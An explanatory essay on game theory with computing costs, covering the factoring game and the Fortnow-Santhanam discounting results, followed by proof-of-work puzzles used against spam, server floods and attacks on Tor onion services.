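Game theory studies how players weigh costs against gains, but its standard models ignore the cost of computing. Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai, in *An Approach to Bounded Rationality*, use the *factoring game* to illustrate this problem. Alice, the poser, sends Bob, the solver, an *n*-bit number of her choice to factor into primes. Alice pays Bob 1 if he succeeds, and he pays her 1 if he fails.

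In ordinary game theory, Bob always wins. A strategy for Bob is a rule that assigns an answer to every number Alice might send, and one such rule assigns every number its correct factors. Bob can pick this rule no matter how hard it is to compute. In practice, Alice can easily write down a random number with thousands of digits, and if factoring is as hard as it seems, Bob will lose.

### Charging for strategies

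Ben-Sasson and colleagues give each strategy a cost and subtract it from the player's payoff. In their main example, two players prepare for a computer chess match with a prize of $100,000. Each can buy program A for $10,000 or the stronger program B for $50,000. White's chances of winning are:

| | Black buys A | Black buys B |
|---|---|---|
| White buys A | 55% | 13% |
| White buys B | 93% | 51% |

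Whatever Black does, program B adds 38 percentage points to White's chances. That is worth $38,000, but B costs $40,000 more than A, so White buys A. For Black, B adds 42 points, worth $42,000, so Black buys B. Black therefore wins 87% of the time, although White has the advantage whenever both use the same program. If the prize were $110,000, White's upgrade would be worth $41,800, so White would buy B as well and win 51% of the time. Similarly, if a poser sets the cost of solving its puzzle just above the solver's expected gain, a small rise in the stakes could make the puzzle worth solving.

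With computing costs included, the two players' payoffs no longer have a fixed sum, which would normally make the game harder to analyse. Ben-Sasson and colleagues avoid this problem by imagining that each player pays the cost of its program to the opponent. Neither player controls the opponent's costs, so these payments don't change either player's best choice, and they make the sum of the payoffs fixed again. Simple learning rules, such as always choosing the best reply to the opponent's average past behaviour, therefore still lead to an equilibrium.

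The model doesn't fit the factoring game very well, because a strategy's cost in the model can't depend on what the opponent does, but the time Bob needs depends on the number Alice sends. Ben-Sasson and colleagues suggest fixing *n* and charging Bob for the number of gates in his factoring circuit. They left the connection between such games and the growth of running times for future work.

### Charging for running time

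*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) removes this restriction. Players choose Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, and each machine has a cost that depends on its input. The cost can represent running time, memory or program length. A player's payoff depends on everyone's private information, actions and costs, so the framework also covers a player who cares only about finishing before a rival.

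In one of their examples, a single player receives a random odd number of about 100 bits and is asked whether it is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. If computing is free, the player should always work out the answer. If a primality test costs $2, declining is best. The large penalty matters because only about one in 35 odd numbers of this size is prime. Always guessing "composite" would lose about $27 on average, but it would beat declining if the penalty were below about $33. A poser that asks yes-or-no questions without demanding a witness therefore needs a penalty large enough to discourage guessing.

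Costs can also leave a game with no *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. Without costs, the only equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is for both players to choose at random. Suppose a program that makes random choices costs 2 and one that always plays the same move costs 1. Against any opponent, some fixed move does at least as well as a random choice and costs less, so neither player randomises. But if both play fixed moves, at least one of them would gain by switching. Halpern and Pass show that an equilibrium always exists if the players choose from a finite set of deterministic programs, have finitely many possible inputs and can randomise at no cost. Alice needs randomness too, because if she always sent the same number, Bob could memorise its factors.

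The framework also assigns a value to hints. Suppose a safe with a 40-bit combination contains a secret worth $1 million. Learning the first 20 bits reveals nothing about the secret, so the usual measure of the value of information is zero. But those bits reduce the search from about a trillion combinations to about a million, so someone who has to pay for computing would buy them. For the same reason, a poser with a planted answer has to protect partial information about it.

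Halpern and Pass assume that the players know what every machine costs to run and can choose the best one for free. Their framework can represent uncertainty about these costs, but the players still need probabilities for the possible values. The framework also doesn't specify how to charge for time, so it doesn't by itself determine who wins the factoring game.

### Payoffs that shrink with every step

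Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, settle the game by making payoffs shrink as the players compute. Before discounting, the winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1. Each player's payoff is discounted only for their own computing time. After *t* steps, Alice keeps a fraction (1 − ε)^*t* of hers, and Bob keeps (1 − δ)^*t* of his.

The discount rates ε and δ reflect both patience and computing speed. Suppose Alice's computer does a million steps a second and Bob's does a trillion. If ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 10⁻¹², both payoffs halve about every 0.7 seconds, so Alice and Bob are equally impatient even though Bob's computer is a million times faster. Fortnow and Santhanam set δ = ε^*c* for a constant *c*, which is 2 in this example.

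Both players use *probabilistic Turing machines*, which can toss coins as they run. Each machine receives 1/ε and 1/δ (rounded up) as input, and Bob's also receives Alice's number. Payoffs are averaged over the coin tosses. A machine that never stops earns 0, and its opponent gets the largest payoff the opponent's move could have earned, discounted for the time the opponent took. Bob therefore can't hurt Alice by stalling. Fortnow and Santhanam only allow payoffs of zero or more, because a player facing a negative payoff would want to compute for as long as possible to shrink it.

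With discounting, a small delay reduces a player's payoff only slightly. Fixed deadlines, such as ten seconds for Alice and a hundred for Bob, would be simpler, but Bob would lose everything if he needed 101 seconds, and a result for one deadline wouldn't show what happens when computers improve. Discounting also removes the need to choose *n* in advance, because the discount rate limits how long a number is worth writing for Alice.

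Fortnow and Santhanam study what happens as computers get faster and both discount rates approach zero. Write *u*_A(*M*, *N*) and *u*_B(*M*, *N*) for the payoffs when Alice uses machine *M* and Bob uses *N*. The pair is a *uniform equilibrium* if, for all other machines *M*′ and *N*′,

lim inf [*u*_A(*M*, *N*) − *u*_A(*M*′, *N*)] ≥ 0 and lim inf [*u*_B(*M*, *N*) − *u*_B(*M*, *N*′)] ≥ 0

as ε → 0. In words, if a player switches to any other fixed program, the gain eventually stays below any positive amount we name. A *strong uniform equilibrium* also has to withstand programs written specially for each value of ε. The most that anyone can gain from such a program must shrink to zero.

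*Game Theory with Costly Computation*, an earlier draft by Halpern and Pass (2008), describes a related equilibrium that survives computer upgrades up to a stated size. There, the players' programs stay the same and don't learn about the upgrade. But in the discounted game, Alice's program reads 1/ε, so she can send a longer number when she gets a faster computer.

Uniform equilibria exist in every two-player game with bounded, computable payoffs, even if each player has infinitely many moves. In the Largest Integer game, for example, whoever names the larger number wins $100, and a tie splits the money. Without discounting there is no equilibrium, because a player can always name a larger number. With discounting there are uniform equilibria, but any that hold however the two discount rates approach zero leave both players with nothing in the limit, because they spend so long writing ever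 larger numbers that the prize loses its value. A contest can therefore use up a strong player's resources without involving a hard problem, but it also uses up the weak player's.

### When factoring is easy

Theorem 1 of Fortnow and Santhanam covers the case where factoring is easy on average. Suppose that, for every random procedure that produces numbers in linear time, some polynomial-time algorithm factors nearly all the numbers that procedure produces. Then, for all sufficiently large *c*, the game has a uniform equilibrium, and in every uniform equilibrium Alice gets 1 and Bob gets 2.

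In one simple equilibrium of this kind, Alice sends the number 2, and Bob uses a slow but reliable program that eventually factors anything. Bob gets the highest possible payoff, and Alice can't get more than 1 because Bob factors whatever she sends.

To show that no other payoffs are possible, Fortnow and Santhanam first limit the length of Alice's number. Suppose ε = 10⁻⁶ and Alice writes a million bits. Even if she wins, she keeps only about 37% of her payoff of 2, or 0.74, which is less than the 1 she would get for sending the number 2 and losing. So in any equilibrium she nearly always sends at most 1/ε bits.

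Bob can then check the length of her number and, if it has at most 1/ε bits, run the fast factoring algorithm. He loses about a millionth of his payoff by reading a million bits. If the algorithm takes much less than *n*^*c* steps, it finishes in much less than 1/δ steps, and Bob loses almost nothing to discounting. He therefore gets 2 in the limit, and Alice gets 1.

Theorem 1 applies even if some numbers are extremely hard to factor, so Alice needs a procedure that produces numbers that are hard to factor on average. The procedure also has to be fast enough for her own discount rate.

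### When factoring is hard

Suppose instead that Alice has a linear-time procedure whose outputs defeat every polynomial-time algorithm, in the sense that no such algorithm factors a fixed positive share of them at infinitely many lengths. Theorem 3 says that for every *c* ≥ 1 there is then a uniform equilibrium in which Alice gets 2 and Bob gets 1. Alice sends a number of about

*n* = (1/ε) / log₂(1/ε)

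bits, and Bob stops at once without trying to factor it.

The number's length grows without limit as ε shrinks, but writing it takes a shrinking share of 1/ε steps, so Alice's loss from discounting approaches zero. Bob gets 1 for stopping immediately, so he does better only if he factors the number before discounting reduces his payoff of 2 to below 1, which happens after about 0.69/δ steps. The table illustrates this for *c* = 2, assuming Alice needs one step per bit.

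| ε | δ | Length of Alice's number | Share of payoff Alice keeps | Steps Bob can afford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 100 bits | 90% | 7 × 10⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² | about 50,000 bits | 95% | 7 × 10¹¹ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁸ | about 33 million bits | 97% | 7 × 10¹⁷ |

In the middle row, Alice sends her number in a twentieth of a second and ends up with about 1.9. Bob has about 0.7 seconds to factor it. By the usual estimate, the number field sieve, the best published method, would take around 10¹³⁰ steps to factor a number of that length.

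Alice could use a much shorter number. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that an Anthropic researcher used the company's model Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit number in September. Claude helped coordinate the computing, according to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026). The result didn't depend on a faster algorithm. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, describes cheaper attacks on 1,024-bit keys but says that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Theorem 3 uses longer numbers because it assumes factoring is far less difficult than experts believe. When *c* = 2, it only needs factoring to take slightly more than *n*² steps, which is about 2.5 billion for *n* = 50,000.

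The proof turns any profitable strategy for Bob into a factoring algorithm. Suppose some program earns Bob 1.2 on average at arbitrarily small discount rates. Failing earns him at most 1, and if he takes at least 2 log(1/δ)/δ steps to succeed, discounting removes almost all of his payoff. To average 1.2, he must often succeed sooner. Fortnow and Santhanam's bounds imply that for about 5% of Alice's numbers, the program factors the number in time with probability about 5%. Running it log *n* times on each of these numbers raises the probability towards 1. The total running time is about *n*^*c*, apart from logarithmic factors, and the theorem assumes that no such algorithm exists.

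Together the theorems tie Alice's chances closely to the difficulty of factoring, but they don't cover every case. If the best algorithm could factor half of Alice's numbers, it would be too weak for Theorem 1 to apply and too strong for Theorem 3.

### Which number should Alice send?

In the basic version of the proof, Alice's number is completely random. That works only if Bob has to find all the prime factors, since most random numbers have a small factor that is easy to find. Finding all of them is much harder, because dividing out the factors below ten million from a random 50,000-bit number leaves a prime only about once in 1,200 cases.

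Alice might prefer to multiply two secret primes, so that she knows the answer. But primes of 25,000 bits would take her too long to find. Only about one odd number in 8,700 is prime at that length, and testing each candidate takes at least 25,000² steps, or about 600 million. She would need around 10¹³ steps to find both primes, and at ε = 10⁻⁶ her payoff would vanish long before she finished. This is why the theorem requires a linear-time procedure. Alice can meet this requirement with much shorter primes, for example by letting their length grow like the fourth root of 1/ε. If factoring takes more than polynomial time in the length of the primes, it also takes more than polynomial time in 1/ε, so Bob still loses in the limit.

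Factoring itself isn't essential. Fortnow and Santhanam say that the same approach works for any one-way function.

### A table of every answer

By Theorem 5, if δ becomes negligible compared with ε, every strong uniform equilibrium gives Alice a payoff of 1 and Bob a payoff of 2, however hard factoring is. For each value of ε, Bob can use a different program that already contains every number of up to 1/ε bits together with its factors. The program's internal states form a tree, and each bit of Alice's number selects a branch. When Bob reaches the end of the number, he is at the right entry and only has to write down the factors. This takes on the order of 1/ε steps, which barely reduces his payoff.

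For Alice's 50,000-bit numbers, the table would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ entries. A more realistic table of 10¹⁵ entries would contain her number with probability about 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰⁰. Fortnow and Santhanam accept that such a large table is infeasible and take the theorem as a sign that strong uniform equilibrium may be too demanding. Their model penalizes running time but not program size, so Bob can avoid computing by using an impossibly large machine.

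Ordinary uniform equilibrium avoids this by allowing only fixed programs, but that may be too strict, since a real solver who buys a faster computer can also write a longer program. Fortnow and Santhanam therefore also consider programs whose size may grow polynomially in 1/ε. Alice can still get 2 in the limit unless polynomial-size circuits can factor a fixed share of numbers at large lengths. Assuming that no such circuits exist is stronger than the assumption in Theorem 3, because circuits can have a different design for each length, including a modest table of precomputed answers.

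### Bob's threat

When factoring is hard, the equilibrium with payoffs (1, 2) still exists. Alice sends 2 because Bob would factor anything she sent, however long it took. If she sent a 50,000-bit number, Bob's program would run until it found the factors, by which time his payoff would be practically zero, although he could have had 1 by stopping at once. Alice would still lose, because her payoff depends on whether Bob succeeds, not on how long he takes.

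Bob's threat isn't credible, because he wouldn't want to carry it out. Game theorists usually exclude such threats by requiring *subgame perfection*, which means that each player's strategy must still be a best response after every possible move. Under this rule, Bob would have to stop when he saw a number too long to factor profitably, and Alice would send one. Fortnow and Santhanam argue that Alice, who moves first, can choose the equilibrium she prefers. They leave it to others to define a version of subgame perfection that suits their model.

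Later work defined similar conditions for other computational games. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) introduces *computational subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which requires strategies to remain in equilibrium at every point in the game, whatever the players' machines have in memory. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) develops a computational version of sequential equilibrium, the standard condition for games in which players can't observe everything. It shows that sequential equilibria of an ordinary game carry over to computational games that represent it.

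### How large an advantage can Bob have?

Theorem 3 allows any polynomial relation between the discount rates. At ε = 10⁻⁶, Bob's speed advantage is a million when *c* = 2 and 10¹⁸ when *c* = 4. Alice doesn't need to know *c*, because the length of her number depends only on her own discount rate. She sends about the longest number she can write without losing much to discounting. If factoring takes more than polynomial time, that number is long enough once ε is sufficiently small.

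Bob would win if his advantage were exponential. If δ were 2^(−1/ε), he could profitably take about 2^(1/ε) steps. Alice can't profitably write a number with many more than 1/ε bits, and Bob could factor such a number just by trying every possible divisor up to its square root. In general, if 1/δ = *f*(1/ε), Alice needs factoring an *n*-bit number to take slightly more than *f*(*n*) steps.

By the same rule, a polynomial-time factoring algorithm might not be enough for Bob to win. Quantum computers are outside the model, but suppose Bob had one that ran Shor's algorithm in *n*³ steps. With *c* = 2, factoring 50,000 bits would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ steps, about 180 times his limit. With *c* = 4, his limit would be 7 × 10²³ steps and he would win easily. If the two players had equally fast computers, Bob would have time for only about 14 steps per bit, and Alice would win unless factoring took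 close to linear time.

A solver might also benefit from seeming slow. *I'd Rather Stay Stupid* (2013) is about games in which a player ends up with less after its own payoffs improve, for example because computing takes less effort. Suppose Alice and Bob each gain 1 if either of them solves a certain problem, and solving it subtracts 0.6 from Alice's payoff. If solving it would subtract 1.5 from Bob's, he won't do it, so Alice does and he gets the full 1. If it would subtract only 0.6 from his, there is also an equilibrium in which Bob solves it and is left with 0.4.

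### What the rules do for Alice

In the (2, 1) equilibrium, Bob does no factoring. The hard number keeps him from winning the larger payoff, but it doesn't use up his computing time. To make him work, Alice would have to send a number he can factor profitably. If factoring takes 10¹¹ steps, Bob does it and keeps about 90% of his 2, or 1.8. The most she can make him do is just under 7 × 10¹¹ steps, which halves his payoff, because he stops at once if the number is any harder.

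This limit depends on how the model discounts time. If the winning payoff is *w* and the losing payoff is 1, Bob is willing to work for at most ln(*w*)/δ steps. Raising *w* from 2 to 200 multiplies this limit by only about 7.6. Economists sometimes use *hyperbolic* discounting instead, in which a player who takes *t* steps keeps 1/(1 + δ*t*) of the payoff. Bob would then work for up to (*w* − 1)/δ steps, and the same increase in *w* would multiply the limit by 199. Fortnow and Santhanam say that their main results hold for both kinds of discounting, so Alice can't use the theorems to predict how long Bob would work for a particular prize.

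The rules also protect Alice from secret shortcuts, because she gets 1 if Bob factors her number, the same as if she had sent the number 2. If there is a 5% chance that Bob has an unpublished factoring method, her expected payoff falls from 2 to 1.95, and sending the long number is still her best choice. Outside the game, someone who poses a hard problem may lose whatever it was protecting if the opponent has a shortcut. In November 2026, Newsroom America reported unsupported rumours that an AI laboratory had a much faster way to factor. A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced cryptographic weaknesses, so a poser can't treat the possibility of a secret shortcut as remote.

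The game does not count the computation needed to check Bob's answer. In practice, if Alice sent a random number, she would have to confirm that Bob's factors multiply to that number and that each is prime. If one factor were nearly 50,000 bits long, a standard primality test would take at least 2.5 billion steps, or over 40 minutes on Alice's computer, and her payoff would vanish within seconds. With a planted answer, she can skip these checks and compare Bob's factors with her own.

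Most importantly, the rules force Bob to face the problem. He can win the larger payoff only by factoring Alice's number, and if he refuses, he gets 1 and Alice gets 2. If he could walk away and get 2 somewhere else, he would have no reason to answer, and Alice's number would not affect him, even if factoring it took 10¹³⁰ steps. The theorems assume that Alice controls something Bob wants, but a real poser has to arrange that itself.

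## When the forced cost deters: junk e-mail, attacks on servers, web crawlers

Some posers already control something that solvers want, such as an inbox, a server's connections or a website's pages. Posers of each kind have required anyone who wants access to solve a puzzle first. They hope to deter spammers, attackers and unwelcome crawlers, but they also have to let honest users in. Alice doesn't have this problem in the factoring game, because Bob is the only other player.

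### Which prices work

Suppose one use of a service, such as delivering one e-mail, is worth *g* to an attacker and *v* to an honest user. The puzzle takes *W* steps. Each step costs the attacker *a* and the honest user *h*, including hardware, electricity and waiting. The attacker gives up if *aW* is greater than *g*, and the honest user stays if *hW* is less than *v*, so the poser needs

*g*/*a* < *W* < *v*/*h*.

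Such a *W* exists only if *v*/*g* is greater than *h*/*a*. Honest users must value the service more than attackers do, by a factor larger than the attackers' advantage in computing costs. For example, suppose a message is worth 0.1 cents to a spammer and 10 cents to an honest sender, whose computing costs 20 times as much per step. Any puzzle that costs the spammer between 0.1 and 0.5 cents will work. If the message is worth 1 cent to the spammer, no puzzle will work, because one that costs the spammer 1 cent costs the honest sender 20 cents.

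The attacker may be able to avoid the puzzle by finding a copy of a web page in an archive, stealing an honest user's password or breaking into the server. If the cheapest way round the puzzle costs *b*, the attacker compares *g* with the smaller of *aW* and *b*. Once *aW* exceeds *b*, making the puzzle harder only burdens honest users. Attackers can also take over other people's machines, which brings *a* close to zero. They can then afford any reasonable *W*, and the poser has to hope that they control too few machines to solve many puzzles.

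An attacker with a limited number of machines sends fewer messages as *W* rises, even if every message is still profitable. A fall in spam therefore doesn't prove that the puzzle has deterred anyone, because the spammers may be solving the puzzles and sending as many messages as their machines allow.

### What an opponent's costs are worth

The economist Thomas Schelling (1967), in *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs*, asked when a country should count its enemy's costs as a gain for itself. It always should in a zero-sum contest, where one side's loss is the other's gain, although it needs an exchange rate to compare the enemy's costs with its own. Someone had asked Schelling whether he would buy a $100 nylon vest to stop a five-cent bullet. He would, if he treasured his life, but the comparison of costs matters to the person buying the bullet, who has spent five cents to impose a cost of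 $100 even if the bullet never hurts anyone. A poser whose puzzle takes little work to make and much more to solve is in the same position.

Deterrence makes no sense in a zero-sum contest, because it depends on an outcome that both sides want to avoid. Schelling distinguishes it from *diversion*, which makes the enemy spend resources it would otherwise use for something worse. For example, Germany devoted up to a third of its military production to air defence at the height of the bombing in the Second World War. Schelling wants the enemy's cost of countering a threat to be prohibitive for deterrence, but "low enough to be attractive, high enough to be costly" for diversion.

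As in the factoring game, the solver works hardest when the work a puzzle requires is just below *g*, and doesn't work at all when it is just above. Diverting a spammer's effort to puzzles does little for the owner of an inbox, because a spammer who solves the puzzle still delivers the spam.

Schelling also warns that the cost imposed on an enemy is a poor measure of the benefit. Suppose an enemy wants 50 missiles to survive an attack. It can buy 100 partly protected missiles at $1 each, of which half would survive, or 50 fully protected ones at $2.20 each. It chooses the first option, for $100. A new weapon that would destroy three-quarters of the partly protected missiles makes it switch to the second, for $110. This costs the enemy only $10 more, but it halves the number of missiles available for a surprise attack, from 100 to 50. If the enemy could also buy flimsy missiles at 53 cents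 each, a quarter of which would survive, it would instead buy 200 of them for $106, and the number available for a surprise attack would double from the original 100.

A spammer faced with a puzzle might send fewer, better-aimed messages, or might take over more home computers. The two responses could burden the spammer equally, but only the first helps anyone else. The second also shifts much of the burden to the computers' owners. Schelling discusses a similar case, in which an occupying army responds to a fuel shortage by leaving the local population without heat.

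### Postage paid in computing time

Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed the first system of this kind after one of them came back from a short holiday to 241 e-mails. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1993), the sender has to compute a *pricing function* of the message, the time and the recipient's address. The function should be moderately hard to compute and easy to check, and a thousand messages should take about a thousand times as much computation as one. In one of their examples, computing the function takes ten seconds and checking it takes a hundredth of a second, so a computer working all day could send at most 8,640 messages.

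Their simplest function is a square root modulo a prime. To find a square root of 13 modulo 23, the sender can raise 13 to the sixth power and divide by 23, which leaves a remainder of 6. The recipient squares 6 to get 36 and checks that dividing by 23 leaves 13. With a 1,024-bit prime, the sender needs about a thousand multiplications and the recipient needs one. The number of multiplications the sender needs grows only in proportion to the number of bits in the prime.

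A second function gives the poser more control. The sender has to forge a kind of digital signature by guessing *k* bits, which takes about 2^*k* attempts, while checking it takes about 2*k* multiplications and one hash. With *k* = 10, the sender needs about a thousand attempts, and the checker needs about 20 multiplications and one hash. Each extra bit doubles the sender's work, as in a hash puzzle.

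Anyone with the secret signing key can skip the guessing, and Dwork and Naor use this as a *shortcut* for honest bulk mail. A conference that wants to notify hundreds of authors would pay a fee to a central authority, which would use the key to compute the answers quickly. Recipients could also keep lists of friends and mailing lists whose messages they accept without a solved puzzle. These exceptions help honest senders for whom *hW* would be greater than *v*, but a spammer could exploit them by stealing the key or pretending to be a friend.

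Adam Back independently proposed Hashcash in 1997 and described it more fully in *Hashcash* (2002). It uses a hash puzzle with no shortcut that someone could steal. An e-mail recipient cannot send a challenge before the message arrives, so the sender makes the puzzle from the recipient's address and the time. The recipient rejects old puzzles and keeps a list of answers already used.

Because senders make their own puzzles, they can also solve them in advance. Back notes that an attacker could spend a year preparing answers that all carry the same date, then use them at once to overload a server. Including an unpredictable public number in each puzzle, such as that week's winning lottery numbers, would limit the head start to a week.

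### Can postage stop spam?

In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton tried to calculate how much computation each e-mail should require. They estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, excluding mailing lists, which they assumed would be exempt.

Laurie and Clayton first considered a spammer who buys computers. A machine cost about a dollar a day, including electricity and an internet connection. Spammers were charging advertisers around 0.005 cents a message but had once charged as much as 0.1 cents, and Laurie and Clayton thought the price could return to that level if puzzles made spam scarcer. At that price, a spammer with 100 machines who wanted to make a profit of $100 a day would need to send 2,000 messages a day from each machine, bringing in $2. To prevent this, each puzzle would have to take more than 43.2 seconds.

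A spammer who steals computers doesn't have these costs, so Laurie and Clayton asked how hard the puzzle must be to reduce spam to 1% of legitimate mail. If spammers control a million machines, the puzzle must limit each machine to 250 messages a day, which means it must take 346 seconds to solve. The table compares the two cases. Its last two rows use data on about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider.

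| | Bought machines | Stolen machines |
|---|---|---|
| Time per puzzle | 43.2 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Spam per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Computing time for 60 honest messages | 43 minutes | 5.8 hours |
| Customers over the daily limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Customers over the hourly limit | 5% | 13% |

The daily figure for bought machines is based on honest senders having computers a quarter as fast as the spammer's. The hourly limits affect more people because many switch on a computer shortly before sending mail, while a spammer's machines run all day.

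The 346-second figure depends heavily on the 1% target. The best commercial filters of the time let through spam equal to about 6% of legitimate mail. To match them, a puzzle would need to take only about 58 seconds, or nearly an hour of computing a day for the average sender. But matching existing filters would hardly justify rebuilding the e-mail system. A botnet (a network of hijacked computers) ten times as large would also raise the 58 seconds to nearly ten minutes.

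Even the 43.2-second puzzle would deter only some spammers. Laurie and Clayton estimated that about 0.003% of messages led to a sale, so one sale took around 33,000 messages, which would cost about $33 at 0.1 cents each. An advertiser making $10 on each sale would stop, but one selling fake medicine for $59.95 that cost $2.50 to make would still make a profit of about $24. In a 2018 exchange, Clayton said that puzzles would only ever "freeze out low profit-margin spam" (quoted in Horsfall, 2018, *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*).

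### Charging suspects more

Laurie and Clayton assume that everyone faces the same puzzle. Liu and Camp (2006), in *When Proof of Work Works*, proposed to vary the puzzle's difficulty with the sender's record. After a filter detects spam from a sender, that sender must solve a puzzle taking about 350 seconds for each of the next 14 messages. Other messages require a ten-second puzzle. New senders also start with the harder puzzle, because about 95% of the mail from previously unseen addresses was malicious.

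In Liu and Camp's simulations, a spammer whose messages the filter catches 99% of the time spent an average of 349 seconds of computing per message. An honest sender whom the filter wrongly flags 1% of the time spent 52 seconds, or 52 minutes a day at 60 messages. The honest sender's average is much more than ten seconds because one false alarm increases the computing required for the next 14 messages, so each message has about a 13% chance of being affected. It is also slightly above the 50 seconds that Liu and Camp treat as the limit for an honest sender, although shorter punishments bring it below that.

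The proposal makes more sense with a weak filter, because a recipient whose filter recognizes 99% of spam could simply delete it. Suppose a filter catches only 30% of a spammer's messages. The chance that it misses 14 in a row is 0.7¹⁴, or about 0.7%. Because the punishment continues after each detection, the spammer has to solve the harder problems more than 99% of the time.

This improves on a fixed *W*, because *W* can be high for suspects without being high for everyone else. But it doesn't make a stolen machine expensive for the thief. A botnet's owner would still send about 250 messages a day from each computer, and would stop only if the machines could earn more doing something else.

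### Reserving every table

Spammers want someone to read their messages, whereas the attacker in a *denial-of-service attack* wants to keep other people from using a service. Juels and Brainard (1999), in *Client Puzzles*, compare the attacker to a saboteur who telephones a restaurant and keeps booking tables under false names until none are left.

Servers were vulnerable to a similar attack. When a computer asked to connect, the server reserved some memory and waited for a confirmation. An attacker could send many requests and confirm none of them. If a server has room for 1,000 unconfirmed connections and keeps each one for 100 seconds, ten false requests a second would keep it full. Juels and Brainard proposed making each client solve a puzzle before the server reserves any memory. If the puzzle takes ten seconds, the attacker needs 100 machines working constantly to keep up that rate,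 while an honest client waits ten seconds to connect.

The server mustn't use up its memory on the puzzles either, and Back explains how it can avoid storing them. It sends each puzzle with a code that only the server can compute, and the client returns both with its answer. The server recomputes the code to confirm that it issued the puzzle. Unlike an e-mail recipient, a server can also choose the challenge itself and make the puzzles harder or easier as its workload changes.

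This defence also fails if solving many puzzles together takes much less work than solving them separately. *Stronger difficulty notions for client puzzles and denial-of-service-resistant protocols* (Stebila, Kuppusamy and colleagues, 2011) gives examples of puzzles that have this flaw but satisfied earlier definitions of a good puzzle. In one design, the server generates every puzzle from the same secret key. If there are 2²⁰ possible keys, solving one puzzle takes about a million steps. But a solver can use those steps to find the key, then answer each further puzzle in about one step. A million puzzles would take about two million steps instead of a trillion.

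Another design requires finding two inputs with the same hash. With a 40-bit hash, finding one such pair takes about 2²⁰ trials, but finding *n* pairs takes only about √*n* times as many, because every new input can match any of the earlier ones. A million pairs therefore take only about a thousand times as much work as one pair, when they should take a million times as much.

To exclude such discounts, Stebila and colleagues put a limit, εₙ(*t*), on the probability that anyone can solve *n* puzzles in time *t*. They require that

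εₙ(*t*) ≈ ε₁(*t*/*n*)

until *t* is long enough to solve all *n* with certainty. In other words, someone who spends an hour on 60 puzzles can't be more likely to solve them all than someone who spends a minute on one. Stebila and colleagues also require that an attacker can't steal a client's answer or redirect it to gain access to something else.

### Tor's auction

Client puzzles were little used for over two decades, partly because they made honest users wait. Operators could usually block the attackers' network addresses or add more servers instead. This is much harder for *onion services*, which are websites and other services that people reach through the anonymity network Tor. Tor hides the addresses of the visitor and the service from each other, so an operator can't tell whether a thousand requests come from one attacker or from many different people.

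Kadianakis, Perry and colleagues (2020) designed a puzzle for onion services that works like an auction, described in *A First Take at PoW Over Introduction Circuits*. Each client chooses how much work to do, and the service handles the requests with the most work first. The service publishes a suggested amount of work, which starts at zero and rises when requests arrive too fast. *Introducing Proof-of-Work Defense for Onion Services* (pavel, 2023) announced the system's release in August 2023.

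To shut everyone else out, an attacker has to do more work than they do for every place in the queue. Suppose the service handles *R* requests a second and the attacker's machines have a total speed of *A*. The attacker can put at most *A*/*R* of work into each request, so a user with a computer of speed *U* can exceed that after about *A*/(*RU*) seconds. Kadianakis and colleagues measured about 5.55 milliseconds to handle a request, so *R* is about 180. The table applies this formula to their three examples of attackers and a user with a 2 GHz computer, assuming that solving speed is proportional to clock speed.

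| Attacker | Total speed | Attacker's upfront cost | User's time to outbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with a few machines | 10 GHz | nothing | 0.03 seconds |
| Small botnet | 10,000 GHz | $400 | 28 seconds |
| Large botnet | 200,000 GHz | $36,000 | 9 minutes |

Kadianakis and colleagues hoped to defend against the first two. They expected a determined user to accept several minutes of computing, but an ordinary one to close the browser. An attacker might not have to outbid the determined users, since bidding slightly more computing than ordinary users will accept is enough to shut out most visitors.

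The service also has to check the answers. If each check takes a millisecond, the service can process only about 790 requests a second before doing any other work, and an attacker could overwhelm it with false answers that took no effort to produce. The designers therefore chose a puzzle whose answers are extremely fast to check.

An auction can discourage an attack even when the work required for each request isn't enough to make the attack unprofitable. The attacker's gain, *g*, comes from keeping people out, so if users can outbid the attacker, *g* falls towards zero and even easy puzzles are not worth solving. The Tor Project's *Proof Of Work (PoW) for Onion Services FAQ* (2026) relies on this argument and predicts that attackers will give up when they see that people are still getting in.

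Botnets seem to be a problem, since their owners don't pay for the electricity. The Tor Project replies that an attacker who uses the machines to solve puzzles gives up the money they could have earned in other ways, such as mining the cryptocurrency Monero. It adds that constant computing makes laptop fans run and phones overheat, which leads people to look for the cause. Laurie and Clayton had argued that a hijacked computer could solve puzzles unnoticed if it gave them a low priority. Low priority keeps other programs running smoothly, but it doesn't cool the machine or save its battery, so the Tor Project has the better argument for laptops and phones, though it is less convincing for a desktop computer in an empty office.

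### Raising the price for everyone else

Lee, Kim and Kang (2025), in *Onions Got Puzzled*, tested the defence by flooding their own onion service for 24 hours, using 30 processor cores. Most honest visitors waited longer than the Tor Browser's 90-second limit without the puzzle, but only a few seconds longer than usual with it.

The test supports the claim that the puzzle protects visitors, but it can't show that the puzzle deters attackers. The simulated attacker kept going all day, and its flood shrank only because its machines couldn't solve harder puzzles fast enough. The Tor Project acknowledges that it is very hard to measure attacks that didn't happen. To find evidence of deterrence, researchers would have to compare how often attackers target services with and without the puzzle, and how long they persist.

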